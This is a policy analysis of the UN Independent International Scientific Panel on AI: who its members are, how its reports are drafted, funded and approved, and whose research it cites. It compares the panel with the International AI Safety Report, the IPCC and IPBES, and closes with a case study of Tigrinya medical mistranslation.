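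### What researchers abroad bring

The eight members who moved abroad may weaken the panel's claim to be global, depending on the purpose of a seat. Kherroubi Garcia treats their moves as a gain, because members who leave remain Senegalese or Iranian and also have experience of living in two places, which colleagues who never moved lack. Kherroubi Garcia acknowledges the "brain drain" from Africa but still thinks the mixture improves the science.

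Counting members by main employer can miss what they know about other countries. Bissyandé is the clearest case on the panel. He would be counted only as a Luxembourg professor, but he also co-founded an AI centre at Université Joseph Ki-Zerbo in Burkina Faso. A scientist who has worked in both countries can probably tell which assumptions in a European study would fail in Burkina Faso, and knows whom to ask to find out.

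Envoy's essay draws the opposite lesson from the IAEA, where its author sat with senior officials from developing countries that had few nuclear scientists. The officials were well qualified, but their countries still depended on knowledge produced elsewhere. Envoy argues that the UN panel likewise includes people through "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity". When Dieng learns something useful on the panel, students and colleagues at Princeton benefit before those at a university in Dakar.

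The critical reading has a further strand. Researchers abroad may have absorbed the methods, funding priorities and professional networks of their hosts. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts four of its own on the panel: Anna Korhonen, Schölkopf, El-Assady and Piotr Sankowski. The UN lists them under Finland, Germany, Egypt and Poland. Belonging to one network does not make four people think alike, but it does make them a less independent sample than their passports suggest. (How much shared training affects a group's judgement is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

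Kherroubi Garcia is mostly writing about what a person knows and Envoy about where institutions are, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. A member abroad may well bring local knowledge to the panel while doing little for research capacity at home. The diaspora members could therefore be as valuable as any others for the accuracy of the report. But if governments want the panel to strengthen African universities, the relevant members are the three who work in Africa. One of them, the Ethiopian Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. The other two, Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda, are the only members whose biographies clearly show an African institution as their main employer.

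Nationality and workplace don't distinguish someone who left their home country at 18 from someone who left at 40 and goes back every summer. Better evidence would include the languages in which members read research, how recently they worked in their home country and how often they publish with colleagues there. The UN's biographies contain too little of this evidence to decide between the two readings for most of the eight.

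### Women and men

The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Women are also half of the 22 members from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. These 11 women outnumber the eight from the Western and Eastern European groups, which partly answers a worry in Envoy's essay that a good gender figure can hide the fact that most of the women come from rich countries.

The gender balance is less even when members are grouped by workplace. Women are 13 of the 23 members who work in the Western group, but only five of the 14 who work in Africa, Asia-Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean. Five of the 11 women from those three regions work in North America or Europe. The panel's gender balance therefore depends a good deal on members from these regions who work in the West, who also make its regional balance look better than it is.

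### Disciplines

Representation ratios can't be calculated for disciplines because there is no agreed baseline: nobody knows what share of the relevant knowledge about AI belongs to economics or nursing. One can still count the members from each discipline and compare the result with the panel's task.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI groups its members' backgrounds into three broad types: core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact. The Panel does not assign individual members to these types, so the balance is hard to judge. Kherroubi Garcia counts two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. The other 32 of the 40 members come from computer science, engineering or other fields.

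Counting members by current work instead of degree gives much the same result. Nine work mainly outside computing and engineering. They include Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology; Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online; Ressa, a journalist; Mateen, who trained as a physician; and Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. The other 31 are mostly computer scientists. No biography describes its subject as an anthropologist, a sociologist or a historian. Teo appears to be the only economist, although the panel has to assess how AI will affect jobs.

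"Computer scientist" covers a wide range of work, however. Several of the 31 study how people use machines, including Ottley, El-Assady and Juho Kim of South Korea. Korolova, whose post at Princeton is partly in public affairs, works on the effects of AI on society. Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers building language technology for African languages, and Teo leads work on SEA-LION, a language model for Southeast Asia. Someone who has built such a model knows from experience where the big commercial systems fail, and a panel of only specialists in those systems might lack that knowledge.

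The panel is more varied than its members' degrees suggest, but most of that variety is within a single profession. Few members study society by other methods, so one absence could leave a subject uncovered. If Livingstone misses a meeting on children, or Mateen misses one on clinical safety, there may be nobody else present with comparable experience.

### Employers

Twenty-six members work mainly at universities or academic research institutes, as far as the biographies show. Seven work for companies, three for public research organisations, one for a news organisation and one for a charity. The other two biographies list no employer. None of the biographies lists a post in a trade union, a consumer group or a patients' organisation.

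The four members whom Oweke counts at large American technology companies appear to be Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. Their nationalities are Ethiopian, French, German and Italian. A count by nationality therefore shows no Americans among the company employees, although a tenth of the panel works for American companies. The three other company members are Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank, Román Orús of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and Dramé.

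Counting only main employers understates the commercial ties. Jian Wang now directs a Chinese research laboratory but founded Alibaba Cloud. Among the academics, Marivate, Sankowski and Tuka Alhanai have each co-founded or become a partner in an AI firm. Brief biographies show that 11 of the 40 members, including these four, have or once had a stake in the industry, though the real number may be higher.

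Four is not obviously too many, given how much the panel needs people who can check the companies' claims. But no member has a main post at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel has less inside knowledge of the leading developers than readers might infer from that number. It still has members whose employers could gain or lose from its findings, and how well it handles that conflict of interest depends on its disclosure rules.

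### The Advisory Body

Only a rough count is possible for the older Advisory Body, because the UN summarises its membership in totals. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, which made it slightly more concentrated by country than the Scientific Panel. At least 27 of those countries had a single member.

The Advisory Body probably had a wider mix of backgrounds than the Scientific Panel. The UN lists public policy, anthropology and human rights among the body's fields, alongside science and technology. That mix suits a body that made recommendations, but the Scientific Panel also has to review research on society.

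### The Safety Report's advisers, writers and reviewers

The Safety Report's contributors should be counted by group, because the groups have very different roles and come from different places. The 2026 edition lists 92 authors: one chair, 33 writers, two advisers to the chair, 24 senior advisers and 32 nominees of governments and international organisations. A measure of diversity based on the full author list therefore mostly counts people who commented on the text.

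The advisers nominated by governments are the most international group. Bengio and colleagues list 13 nominated by countries in the Western European and Others group, nine by countries in Asia-Pacific, three each by countries in Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one by a country in Eastern Europe. The Western group's share of these advisers is 3.0 times its share of UN member states, compared with 2.5 times for the UN panel by nationality. Africa's share is 0.4 times its share of member states, compared with 0.7 times for the UN panel. These figures exclude nominees of international organisations. The UK government listed an American nominee in July 2025, but the United States is not among the 29 nominating countries in the report of February 2026.

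The project lists its 24 senior advisers, all researchers, separately from the government nominees. Two are at Tsinghua University in China, one is in Brazil and one is in Chile. Most of the others work in North America or Europe, and none of the 24 is listed with an African institution.

The concentration is much greater among the writers. Of the 31 out of 33 who give an institution, 11 work at American ones and about as many at British ones. The rest work in Canada and continental Europe, except Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. By the same measure, 22 of the UN panel's 40 members work in North America or Europe, including Russia. Some of the Safety Report's writers may well bring the experience of two countries that Kherroubi Garcia values in the UN's members, but the report does not publish their nationalities, so readers cannot tell from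 the list.

The reviewers are more varied than the writers. About 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies commented on drafts. At least five are African, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda. Others include NASSCOM, the Indian technology industry's trade association, and Old Ways New, an Indigenous-led Australian consultancy. Most of the large American AI developers also commented, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

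Four of the UN panel's 40 members have also had roles in the Safety Report, including Bengio, who chairs both. Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist, are senior advisers to the report, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to it. Australia's adviser to the report, Liming Zhu, works for the national research agency CSIRO, which also employs the UN panel's Australian member, Qinghua Lu. Some overlap is natural because both bodies look for well-known AI researchers.

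## Who drafts, reviews, approves and pays for the reports

The 2026 Safety Report has 92 authors, but only the chair has the final say over its wording. The UN Scientific Panel's 40 members share that power, but a member's influence still depends on how many meetings they can attend, how staff turn discussion into text, and what happens when members disagree. A membership list shows who could have influenced a report, which may be many more people than actually did.

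### How a passage gets into the Safety Report

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a statement of principles and procedures. They cover only the project's first report, but the government was still directing readers to them in July 2025, before the second report.

In a hypothetical example, the chair has appointed the writers and decided that the report's scope includes how well chatbots' safety filters work in Swahili. One of the writers drafts a passage on the subject with the lead writers, and senior advisers and outside reviewers comment on it. The Expert Advisory Panel, which must meet at least twice for each report, also gives feedback on drafts. Kenya's nominee objects that the passage overstates how well the filters work. The secretariat collates the advisers' comments and coordinates the edits, and the writer revises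 the passage.

If another country's nominee then objects to the revision, the chair and the secretariat look for wording that both nominees can accept. If they can't find any, the chair decides. Nobody votes, and no nominee has a veto. The nominees give only technical feedback. Kenya's nominee, for example, can point to a study that the writer missed but does not approve the report on Kenya's behalf.

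Because one person is in charge, the project can publish about once a year, and no government can block a finding it dislikes. But much depends on the chair's judgement. A chair who knows no Swahili has to ask someone else whether the Kenyan objection is sound, and most of the writers and senior advisers work in North America or Europe.

The secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests advanced AI models. The secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers and how to make the report suitable for policymakers. The chair can overrule it on both, but it also condenses comments into a list of edits, which gives it some influence over which comments lead to changes. According to the UK government (2025), the participating countries have agreed that Britain will provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home.

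### Disagreement in the Safety Report

When scientists disagree, the procedures require the report to explain where and why, and to present the debate objectively, even if nobody working on the report holds the minority view.

The Expert Advisory Panel receives a near-final version of the report, and any member who still objects can ask for a footnote or appendix note recording the disagreement. The chair keeps control of the main text.

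The UK government offers this option only to the advisory panel. Writers, senior advisers, the African organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition and the many countries without a nominee have no equivalent right under the procedures.

### The UN panel's first three months

The UN General Assembly gave the UN Scientific Panel four guiding principles: independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity, and inclusive participation. Oweke points out that the Assembly did not set out how the panel should make its rules of procedure. The panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs were responsible for these rules, whereas in the IPCC and IPBES a plenary of all the member governments decides them.

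In March 2026, Guterres told the first meeting of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that members would establish their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment within a few months (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel first met in person in Madrid in April. It says the work took three months, with one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 online meetings, or four to five a week. At the launch, Ressa said that members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the UN's automatic transcript.

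Three people from the United Nations University, the UN's research arm, gave the panel's members "editing and drafting support". They answered to the panel on content and to their university only on administrative matters. This is a sensible safeguard, but drafters could still make many small choices of emphasis when 40 busy people have six weeks to agree on a text.

The secretariat also included nine rapporteurs from other parts of the UN: three from UNESCO, two each from the ITU and the UN human rights office, and one each from the industrial development organisation and the peacekeeping department. The panel's note on reporting lines covers the three drafters but not the rapporteurs. Whom the rapporteurs report to matters because UN bodies with AI mandates compete for money and territory, as Oweke describes. Governments had wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical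 help, and they did not want the secretariat in the UN's digital office. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that office now coordinates the secretariat, which may also give "substantive support" if the panel asks.

The UN panel described its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that most of this consultation had not yet happened. The Safety Report's team received comments from dozens of companies and civil-society groups before publication. Fewer outsiders therefore probably read the UN report before publication, though its authors came from more countries than the Safety Report's writing group.

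### What "broad consensus" leaves out

The UN panel's members describe their report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. They took most of this wording from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose 2024 report has a nearly identical disclaimer. Both texts describe the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

The rule is reasonable for 40 people working quickly, because if every member had to accept every sentence, any one of them could hold up the report. But the panel did not define how much agreement counts as broad, so a reader can't distinguish a finding that 39 members supported from one that 25 supported.

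Readers also can't tell whether the dissenters wanted stronger or milder warnings. Ressa told reporters that a group like this builds towards the centre and that the report is "the minimum we all agree on", which suggests that some members would have preferred stronger warnings. But her description, if taken literally, conflicts with the disclaimer, because a report that contains only what everyone agrees on would not need one. Some members may have found parts of the text too alarming.

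*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for playing down disagreements among its members, and points out that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The panel's report does cover some disagreement among researchers. According to Ressa, it identifies macroeconomics and labour markets as areas where the science does not yet allow confident conclusions. But it records no disagreement among the panel members themselves.

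This omission is a particular problem for a panel whose members the UN chose partly for regional diversity, because dissent is some of the best evidence of whether people from different places read the research differently. If all eight African members had objected to a passage on health chatbots, the published text could look the same as if they had written it.

Some members live under governments that might punish an unwelcome opinion or press for a convenient one. The panel could protect them by publishing minority positions without names, along with the number of members who held each one. Tucker and colleagues make a similar proposal. They ask the panel to state its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority views, and use standard terms for its confidence in each finding.

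### Procedures since July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an advance unedited version on 21 September, the week world leaders gathered in New York. The panel promises on the brief's web page to post updated versions and list the earlier ones. Readers will be able to see what changed, but not who asked for the changes. The panel also repeated in a press release that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings do not need UN approval.

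These practices are useful but fall well short of rules of procedure. Neither of the two publications listed on the panel's website, the Preliminary Report and the brief, sets out how members weigh evidence or settle disputes. Oweke expects the briefs to receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, which makes it more important to know who checked the briefs.

How the panel chooses its subjects is also unclear. Ressa mentioned in July that members had discussed a brief on children. The panel began instead with the breach at Hugging Face, and may have had good reason to, since the breach was recent and serious. But Tucker and colleagues had already complained that the Preliminary Report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They argue that, without a published method for ranking topics, outsiders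 cannot tell whether a choice was carefully considered or simply reflects the habits of the members present, though they do not doubt those prominent members' integrity.

The panel has until the next Global Dialogue to settle these questions for its first full annual report. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the dates as 3 and 4 May 2027.

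### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

In the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Scientists assess the evidence and write the underlying report. Approval requires consensus, so a single determined delegation can hold up a sentence.

The main benefit of having governments approve a summary sentence by sentence is that they can't easily dismiss it later as the work of foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, argued that deep involvement by states could give scientific conclusions political legitimacy and build policymakers' will to act. It recommended that the UN produce broad reports of this kind over several years, while a separate body published annual assessments of the risks from advanced AI. It also warned that a UN process led only by scientists might dilute the material on AI risks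 without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every state.

The UN later created almost exactly what Carnegie had warned against. Judging by the panel's first report, the worry about dilution seems overstated, since critics object that catastrophic risk gets too much space. The worry about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because governments had no part in the text and so have little reason to defend it.

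One drawback of approval is the time it takes. Oweke puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and an IPBES cycle at three, which leaves room for extensive review, but AI changes too quickly for such long cycles. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that rate held, a six-year cycle would span 10 to 18 doublings, and the capabilities chapter would be obsolete long before governments approved it.

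Approval also lets governments press for weaker wording. Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and Tucker and colleagues regard it as the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. When a reporter at the UN launch raised the comparison with the IPCC, Bengio referred to "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. He said people who had seen the wrangling had advised the panel to keep the science separate from the policy debate, because mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts.

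Governments can still question the UN panel. It may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and Bengio and Ressa met member states on 19 June, less than two weeks before publication. States asked many questions about the AI divide and the concentration of power, but they could not amend the text.

### The Oxford proposal

A proposal from Oxford would have given governments more power than they have over the UN panel, but less than they have at the IPCC. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. Each region might have three or four reserved seats, with the rest open to any state. The leading AI countries would be expected to hold some of the open seats.

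A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report, drawing on the work of four specialist groups. The experts would decide by consensus, but the report would by norm include every credible position, so they could agree on the text even where they disagreed on the substance. The council would then review the report and try to approve it by consensus. If that failed, it could approve the report by a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' wording would also require a two-thirds majority.

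In a council of 40, a two-thirds majority is 27 states, so it would take 14 objectors to hold up the report, whereas a single objector can do so at the IPCC.

| Process | Who drafts | What governments need to change a sentence | Time per full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists | Consensus, for the summary | Six to seven years |
| Oxford proposal | 15 to 20 experts | 27 of 40 council votes | One year |
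| Safety Report | Writers whom the chair appoints | No such power | About one year |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 members, with staff support | No such power | One year |

The two-thirds rule keeps a lone objector from blocking agreement, but it would let 27 governments rewrite a finding that every expert supported. If the G77 held seats in proportion to its share of the UN's membership, it would have about 28 of the 40 and could amend the report without any outside votes. The bloc rarely agrees on everything, and the seats expected to go to leading AI countries might reduce its share, but richer states that opposed any government influence would have been unlikely to accept the risk.

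Morse and colleagues included a partial protection against governments softening conclusions. The specialist groups would publish their own reports as preliminary drafts before the annual report reached the council, so anyone could compare the two versions. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, and the UN panel could do something similar without a council by publishing its working groups' drafts.

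### Who pays

The General Assembly gave the UN panel little guaranteed money. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes the Assembly's request for secretariat support "within existing resources" and its appeal for voluntary contributions that donors disclose publicly. The negotiators' draft of 17 July 2025 (UN, 2025) had listed companies, financial institutions and foundations among the possible donors. The UN had little money to spare, and Guterres began the July 2026 launch by complaining that member states do not always pay their dues in full or on time.

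The panel was supported by the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and by the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money originally came from the technology industry. The secretariat says that the panel could not have done its work without them. It does not disclose the amounts, the conditions, or how much of the support was money and how much was help in kind. Spain hosted the plenary in Madrid, so part of its contribution may have been the venue.

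The missing details matter because a donor that paid for most of the drafting staff might threaten the panel's independence, while one that paid for a few flights would not. Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that a panel warning about AI power concentrated in a few rich countries and companies relies on money from three wealthy governments and a technology fortune. They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no donor funds a particular output. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received Omidyar money and disclosed this in a note below the article.

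Poorer countries could diversify the donor list only by paying for a UN body meant to help them. It would be more realistic to have several donors from different regions, none of them indispensable, and to publish how much each one gives.

The Safety Report depends even more on one country, Britain. The main sponsor is therefore easy to identify, but the project could be left without staff if the British government changed its priorities. Having a single host also gives other governments a reason to see the report as British, no matter how many of them nominate advisers.

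### Conflicts of interest and the panel's safeguards

Tucker and colleagues argue that the UN panel has not established its independence from companies or states. Their argument is weaker for states than for companies, because the panel had full discretion over the report's content and its findings need no UN approval. Governments therefore do not filter the text as they do at the IPCC.

The panel also cites its members' legal status. As UN "experts on mission", they have each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN regulations govern their conduct. This protects a member whose ministry tries to influence the report. It does much less to prevent bias in a member whose salary, shares or next research grant depends on a company in the report, because that member could favour the company without being instructed to.

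For those cases the panel relies on disclosure. The June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to declare conflicts of interest, but the adopted resolution requires it. The World Health Organization goes further and discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports, so outsiders can object in time.

The panel must also decide what to do after a member discloses a conflict of interest. Suppose a member works for a company that gives away its AI models, and the panel is drafting a passage on the dangers of doing so. The member may understand the subject better than anyone else present and also have the most to gain from a mild conclusion. The panel could ask the member to explain the technology and then leave while the others settle the wording. Tucker and colleagues propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. They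 add that the committee would need help from member states and the UN Secretariat.

The panel could, however, publish its members' interests, its test for consensus and summaries of its meetings without waiting for anyone else. This would cost little, and under the present safeguards outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

### Who can afford to take part

An adviser to the Safety Report may attend as few as two meetings, comment on drafts and have little influence. Members of the UN panel share in every decision, but they faced more than 60 online meetings in three months, without pay. Few members can have attended them all. Those who could make the time had more chances to influence the text, as did those with assistants to read the literature for them.

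The burden of time zones does not follow the usual divide between rich and poor countries. A call at 14:00 UTC in May begins at 7 a.m. in California, 10 a.m. in Montréal, 4 p.m. in Zürich and Pretoria, 5 p.m. in Kampala, 10 p.m. in Manila and Singapore, 11 p.m. in Seoul, and midnight in Sydney. African members share Europe's working day, while members in East Asia and Australia have to work late or miss the discussion. More than half the panel works in North America or Europe, so an organiser who picks the most popular hour will keep favouring members there. Rotating the hour would spread the burden and cost nothing.

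Money is the bigger obstacle for members at poorer institutions. The General Assembly encouraged donors to pay for travel by people from developing countries, but the panel held one plenary in three months, so flights were a small part of the burden. A university with few staff may not be able to release a lecturer from teaching, whereas a large technology company can treat panel work as part of an employee's job. Unpaid service therefore favours people whose employers can spare them, including those who work for the companies that the panel has to assess.

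Morse and colleagues expected the workload to make some experts leave early, and suggested pairing each specialist group with an institution that could preserve the group's experience. The pairing would also give the institution's staff more influence as members came and went. Paying members, or paying their universities to cover their teaching, would address the workload more directly. The money would probably have to come from the same voluntary donors, so the UN would need to publish the amounts and keep donors from choosing whom they supported.

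## Whose research counts as evidence

Paying members would help more of them take part, but it would not change the research available to them. A panel that reviews existing research can use a study only if someone has carried it out, the members can find and understand it, and their rules let them cite it. Research from poorer countries or in less widely spoken languages is less likely to meet each of these conditions. A panel with members from 37 countries can therefore write a report based mostly on research from a few of them.

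### Where the research comes from

In its Preliminary Report, the UN Scientific Panel acknowledges that the evidence on AI's impacts is "concentrated in high-income, English-language contexts" and that the infrastructure for evaluating AI is just as lopsided.

The panel does not count safety or evaluation papers by country, but its figures on models and computing power show who is best placed to write them. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. A researcher in Nairobi can test a finished model through its public interface but usually can't find out how the developer trained it. Private firms built 91% of the notable models, and they largely design the safety tests for their own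 systems. Much of the evidence on the most capable models therefore comes from a few companies in two countries. (Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so research on evaluation is probably less concentrated than these figures suggest.)

Economists face a different obstacle, a lack of records. The panel compares an American study with Danish data. The American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while the Danish data show almost no effect. Both countries are rich and keep detailed employment records. If their results differ this much, neither is a reliable guide to Nigeria or Bangladesh, where most people work informally and are not on any payroll. The panel warns that policy based on current evidence may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

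It does cite some work from elsewhere, including a study of Latin America by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank. The researchers found that exposure to generative AI was highest among urban, educated workers in formal jobs. But exposure is an estimate of which jobs AI could affect, so the study can't replace the missing data on what has happened to workers.

The titles in the reference list can make it look more balanced than it is. Seven of the 386 entries name Africa or an African country, and only four name the United States or one of its states, mostly because researchers tend to name the country in the title when they study Rwandans but not when they study Americans.

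Wider membership can't fill these gaps, because the panel does no new research. Members can still tell funders what is missing. The panel ends its report with seven examples of evidence gaps, such as labour-market effects and the AI supply chain. These examples don't include the shortage of research from poorer countries, although the panel raises it twice in earlier chapters.

### Languages of search and publication

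IPBES has tried harder than most bodies to use varied sources. Lynch, Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2021) examined eight IPBES assessments in *Culturally diverse expert teams have yet to bring comprehensive linguistic diversity to intergovernmental ecosystem assessments*. The experts had 106 nationalities, but 96.6% of the references were in English. In the assessment of Asia and the Pacific, only five of 3,368 references were in another language.

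Other literature was available. Lynch and colleagues cite a survey in which more than a third of scientific documents on conservation were not in English. They also found that authors based in China accounted for 1.1% of the references, although China produces between 8% and 12% of the papers in the relevant fields.

A later IPBES assessment, on how people value nature, made unusual efforts to do better. Its 84 experts and 11 review editors came from 47 countries and spoke 51 languages. *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence informing international environmental science–policy platforms* (Guibrunet, González-Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) sampled 1,682 of the assessment's 13,067 sources and found that 96% were in English. Three quarters of the sampled sources had a first author working in the Western European and Others group. The researchers had all worked on the assessment,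 so they had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

| Assessment | Nationalities of experts | References in English |
|---|---|---|
| Eight IPBES assessments | 106 | 96.6% |
| IPBES values assessment | 47 | 96% (sample) |
| UN Preliminary Report | 37 | 99.2% (by title) |

The figure for the Preliminary Report comes from sorting all 386 numbered references, including some repeats, by the language of their titles. Three have titles in languages other than English: a French government page about mental health and two Russian company posts about new AI models. None of the three is a research paper, and no title on the list is in Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

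The comparison with biodiversity is a little unfair to the AI panel, because computer scientists publish mainly in English wherever they work. Even the technical reports on the panel's list from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen are in English. A search in Chinese would probably add few papers on how models work, but it could add much more on how people use them, because court rulings, labour surveys, hospital incident reports and local journalism usually appear in the local language.

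Diverse members do help find such material. In the IPBES values assessment, 44% of sources came from experts' own knowledge rather than a formal literature review, and Guibrunet and colleagues found that these tended to be the most regionally varied. Structured keyword searches mostly turned up academic work. Only ten of the 29 literature reviews covered any language besides English, so many of the experts' 51 languages went unused.

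The same thing seems to have happened on the UN panel, whose report cites work by three of its own members. Tuka Alhanai co-wrote a paper on African languages, and Bilal Mateen co-wrote a Kenyan study of AI support for clinicians. The estimate that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems comes from a paper by Anna Korhonen and colleagues. Members are chosen partly for their expertise, but they then have to judge their own work, and the report would be stronger if it marked those citations.

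Language also affects who can read these bodies' reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its executive summary in the six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. When Lynch and colleagues studied IPBES, its policy was to publish summaries in six languages and full reports in English. The UK government issued an Arabic executive summary of the Safety Report's interim edition.

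The UN panel states in its full report, but not in the executive summary, that its evidence comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. A Spanish-speaking official who relies on the summary therefore gets the findings without the warning that they may not apply locally. Machine translation of the full report would now solve most of this problem in Spanish or Chinese, but it is least reliable in the languages where official translations are rarest.

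### Which sources the rules let in

The Safety Report's rules on sources are deliberately loose. Because the field moves quickly, the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* does not require every source to be peer-reviewed. It says writers should cite "only high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of the evidence, but its rule on sources does not define high quality.

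The IPCC is stricter and requires its authors to give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use grey literature, such as reports from governments, companies and charities, if they check its quality themselves. Newspapers and magazines generally don't count as valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media are not acceptable. These rules suit the IPCC's long reporting cycle, but a panel that reports on AI every year would often find that a model had gone out of use before a journal accepted the first paper about it.

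The references in the UN Scientific Panel's report show what its members accept as evidence, though the report sets out no rule on sources. The report cites many preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review), as well as company blogs, consultancy reports and at least eight items from newspapers, news agencies and magazines.

Each policy helps some researchers more than others. A preference for peer-reviewed journals favours people at well-funded universities who write easily in English. Guibrunet and colleagues cite evidence that editors and reviewers are stricter with researchers from the Global South, and that few of them sit on editorial boards. Accepting preprints helps anyone who can't wait for a journal, including small groups working on African languages, though large laboratories can produce many more preprints. An undefined standard of "high quality" favours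 whoever the writers already trust, and most of the Safety Report's writers work in North America or Europe.

Rules that accept company documents as evidence benefit companies most. The Preliminary Report's reference list does not give individual authors' workplaces, but one can sort the corporate authors by headquarters. Excluding news outlets, 21 entries name a company as author: eleven from the United States or Britain, four from China, three from Russia, and one each from India, Japan and South Korea. Nine of the ten entries from outside the United States and Britain appear only in a box about open models, mostly as proof that the models exist, while the American and British firms supply evidence on safeguards, cyber risks and economic effects.

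A panel can hardly refuse to use developers' own documents, because often only the developer has tested the model. It can say whose claim it is repeating, but the UN panel does not always do so. It reports that an AI health assistant in "a national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a foreign rival. The text names neither system. The source in the reference list is a magazine article about a SberHealth product that runs on a model from Sberbank, which employs panel member Andrei Neznamov. Nothing shows that he proposed the example, but a reader would want to know about the connection. Under the IPCC's rules, the panel would have had to look for the study behind the article.

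UN documents also need checking. The panel, citing UNCTAD, repeats a loose version of the claim about 118 countries, saying that they "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". It mentions the Advisory Body's report elsewhere, so its members could have checked the original count.

### Medical translation into Tigrinya

Suppose a health ministry asks whether clinics can use machine translation to give patients instructions. A reviewer who reads only tests in English, French and Spanish will find that the technology works well, and may advise the ministry to go ahead with occasional checks.

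The answer is very different for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The UN panel estimates that it has 7 to 9 million speakers, while *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) puts the number at over 10 million. Developers have few texts in both English and Tigrinya to train on, and little commercial reason to pay for more. According to the survey *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), most studies of translation to or from Tigrinya used fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs, and mistranslations and omissions remain frequent.

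Scores alone would not show how serious these errors are. Many researchers use a measure called BLEU, which counts how many runs of one to four words in a machine translation also appear in a human one. The UN panel cites a case in which a system turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". If one compares the two sentences in English, five of the six single words match, as do four of the five pairs, three of the four triples and two of the three runs of four. BLEU combines these as a geometric mean:

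(5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.76

That is a BLEU score of 76 out of 100, while the best score the survey mentions for one group of Tigrinya systems is 32.64. BLEU is normally calculated over a whole set of sentences, and the result in Tigrinya itself would differ, but in general one wrong word takes few points off the score, even when it replaces a medicine with a poison.

Finding the error required people who could read Tigrinya and knew what the sentence should mean to a patient. Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues published the work in 2025, and the UN panel took its examples from it. The panel also cites translations of smallpox as syphilis and gonorrhoea as diabetes, but does not say whether the same systems produced them. It concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes uses unless developers have adapted, constrained and tested it for the language and culture concerned. Tests limited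 to well-resourced languages would have supported a much milder conclusion.

This evidence reached the panel because the researchers wrote about Tigrinya in English and published at a major peer-reviewed international conference. A nurse's record of the same mistakes, written in Tigrinya, would probably not have reached it. Bilingual researchers are therefore an important link between local experience and international assessments, but there are few of them. There are also fewer supporting sources than the reference list suggests, because the panel lists the Nigatu paper three times under different numbers. Two other entries on health care in African languages have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them contains an error.

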